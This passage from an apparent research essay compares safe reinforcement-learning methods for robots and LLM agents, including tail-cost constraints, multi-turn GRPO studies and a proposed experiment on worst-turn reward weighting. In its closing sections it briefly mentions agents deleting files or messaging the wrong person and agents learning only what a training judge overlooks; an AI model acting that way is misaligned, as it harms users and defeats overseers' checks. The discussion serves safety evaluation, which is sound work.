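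They first tested five standard methods that limit average cost. The robots had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and the cost counted violations over as many as 1,000 steps. In three such navigation tasks, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. These are the results for PointGoal1, the one task on which they tested all five methods:

| Method | Task reward | Average cost | Average cost of worst tenth |
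|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

The paper's title fits only the method in the last row, which kept its average cost within the budget but not its tail cost. The other four methods exceeded the budget on average too, so reporting mean cost would have been enough to show the problem. Across all the navigation results, only two other entries show the same pattern as the last row, and in both the robot earned almost no task reward.

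Tetteh and Fleming then tried to reduce violations in the tail with four families of stronger constraints. One, a worst-turn method, predicts the highest violation still to come and steers the robot away from it. Another gives the robot the amount left in its budget. The other two use CVaR, one to adjust the overall penalty and the other to penalize individual actions with a bad predicted tail.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, task reward fell towards zero but cost in the worst tenth stayed above about 130, so a robot that gives up on its goal can evidently still run into hazards. Tetteh and Fleming fully tested 17 settings on PointGoal1, including one without any constraint, and none was tail-safe. Each setting had only one training run, but bad luck is unlikely to explain all 17 failures.

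### Where the tail came under control

In a second group of tasks, robots ran or hopped under a speed limit, and each step above the limit added 1 to the cost. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, penalizes the worst quarter of predicted costs and, during training, also steers the robot towards actions that might turn out better than expected. It was tail-safe in every run on three of the four speed-limit tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth, but it was not tail-safe on any of the navigation tasks.

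Crediting the tail penalty requires comparing it with another version Tetteh and Fleming trained, which penalizes the mean of the predicted costs. The table covers two tasks, with three runs per version.

| Version | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah worst tenth | Hopper reward | Hopper worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| Mean in place of the tail | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
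| Tail penalty, no exploration nudge | 2,908 | 0 | 1,162 | 5.4 |

The version that used the mean controlled the tail just as well. Its higher reward on Hopper may be chance, since rewards there varied by several hundred points between runs. The full method also had only half as much training on HalfCheetah. Even so, these results give no evidence that the tail penalty helped.

Lowering the training budget for average cost also worked, at least in single runs. With a budget of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian reached a worst-tenth cost of zero on HalfCheetah. WCSAC, another method that penalizes a predicted tail, ended with a worst-tenth cost of about 180 on Hopper. In these experiments, a tail objective was neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe tail.

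Tetteh and Fleming argue that the tail is controllable when the policy can reliably produce trajectories that are both safe and high in reward. On HalfCheetah, all 200 of OQ-SAC's test trajectories were within the budget, with a median reward of 2,931. On one of the navigation tasks, the safe trajectories earned almost no reward. On another, some safe trajectories earned a good reward, but only 7% of all trajectories were safe.

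Part of this is true by arithmetic. If the ten highest-cost trajectories out of 100 have an average cost of 25 or less, at least one of them has a cost of 25 or less, and so do the other 90, because their costs are no higher. A tail-safe policy therefore has at least 91 safe trajectories in 100, whatever made it safe, so counting them after training restates that the policy is tail-safe more than it explains why.

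Frequent safe and successful trajectories aren't enough, either. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, training once at each setting. With one hazard, 90% of trajectories were safe and those earned a high reward, but the worst tenth still had an average cost of 41. With two hazards, 94% were safe, but the robot earned no reward. The six unsafe trajectories must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce the reported tail average of 116. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and that every task with a controllable tail involved running or hopping while every failure involved navigation.

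GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that turns up among its attempts. If none of them is both safe and successful, a stricter return mainly teaches the agent to give up something it was rewarded for. SaFeR-Steer is consistent with this explanation. Its imitation stage makes safe and helpful dialogues common from the start, and removing that stage lowered safety by 31 points, about seven times the loss from removing the special return. Before training, a developer could sample a few hundred attempts from the starting model and count how many finish the task without a lapse. If the count is close to zero, better demonstrations would probably help more than a different aggregation rule.

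### Better trajectories without better turns

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that training on whole trajectories often doesn't improve individual turns. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters using GRPO and a reward for the final outcome. They then put the trained and untrained 4B models in identical situations and sampled 16 next actions from each.

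Two of their tasks let the researchers score a single action objectively. In DeepCoder-MT, where the agent writes and revises programs, the score is the share of tests the program passes. In FrozenLake, a grid game, the researchers can calculate exactly how good each move is. The trained model chose better actions in only 46.8% of situations on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake.

The result reversed when the models had to recover from a mistake. The researchers damaged a program or made a move that took the agent away from its goal, then let each model continue. The trained model chose better actions than the untrained model in about two-thirds of situations. It succeeded in 51.3% of FrozenLake attempts, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model, and in 38.5% of DeepCoder-MT attempts, compared with 22.9%.

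So the trained agent had become better at recovering from mistakes but not at avoiding them. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. This makes sense under an outcome reward, because an agent that makes a mistake and recovers gets the same reward as one that makes none.

Agents also need enough turns to recover. With only a quarter of the usual number of turns, the trained 4B model did no better than the untrained one on any of four tasks. With the full number, its success rate within eight attempts was 4 to 13 percentage points higher than the untrained model's.

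Zhu and colleagues point out the danger for irreversible actions, such as financial transactions or database changes. An agent can fix a damaged program on the next turn, but skill at recovery helps little once a payment has gone through. This is the best argument in these results for scoring turns as well as outcomes. It doesn't show that the minimum is the right way to combine the scores, because the researchers measured average step quality, not the worst step, and the steps they scored badly were unhelpful rather than harmful. A worst-turn reward might also weaken the recovery skill that improved, since it gives an agent no credit for repairing a mistake.

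Step scores helped when they were exact. On FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its calculated value made the agent much less dependent on a long run of turns. But GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong language model, couldn't score steps reliably across tasks.

Zhu and colleagues made a simpler change that worked more broadly. During training, they randomly varied the maximum number of turns from a tenth of the usual number up to all of it. Step quality on DeepCoder-MT held steady or rose slightly, even though the agent received no scores for individual steps. With a quarter of the usual turns, success rates averaged 7.5 points higher than after standard training, and they were no lower at full length. A tight turn limit could make agents less safe, though, because checking before a deletion uses up a turn.

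### Varying λ and nothing else

The missing experiment would vary only $\lambda$. Five sets of agents would train on the mixture with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, from the pure mean to the pure minimum. All would start from the same model after the same demonstrations, with the same tasks, training judge and number of updates. GRPO should divide by the group's standard deviation here, so that changing $\lambda$ doesn't also change the size of the updates.

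The tasks would take place in a simulated computer and last about 10, 50 or 100 turns. To separate the effect of length from the effect of extra temptation, half of them would contain exactly one risky decision, such as which folder to delete, however long the task. The other half would contain one every ten turns. The long tasks with one risky decision should show whether the mean dilutes lapses in practice, as it does in theory. The long tasks with many should show whether agents trained on the minimum start to quit.

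A judge from a different developer would score the test trajectories, and a program would confirm deletions and messages sent to the wrong person. Otherwise, an agent that had only learned what the training judge overlooks would look safe. The researchers would report three results for every value of $\lambda$ and every length: the average worst-turn score, the number of violations per attempt and the share of tasks completed. The worst-turn score alone would make agents trained on it look safer than they are. It would also not count a second deletion, and an agent that did nothing could get a perfect score.

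The experiment would have to be large because serious lapses are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% and a 1% violation rate at the 5% significance level, it would need about 2,300 test attempts for each value of $\lambda$ at each length. Training runs also vary, so each value needs several runs. Five runs for each of the five values would make 25.

Tetteh and Fleming's robots became tail-safe on some tasks when training only required a lower average cost, so a sixth set of agents should train on the mean with much lower scores for serious lapses. If those agents match the ones trained on the minimum, developers can get the same protection by changing the scores, while keeping a return that counts every lapse.

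If violations instead fall steadily as $\lambda$ rises, while task completion stays level at all three lengths, that would be strong evidence for worst-turn reward. If completion also falls, the fair comparison is between agents that complete equally many tasks, since any agent can avoid deleting files by doing less work. If $\lambda=1$ is safest at 10 turns but not at 100, the most likely cause is false alarms from the judge, which the researchers could check by counting how often the lowest-scoring turn in a training trajectory was harmless.
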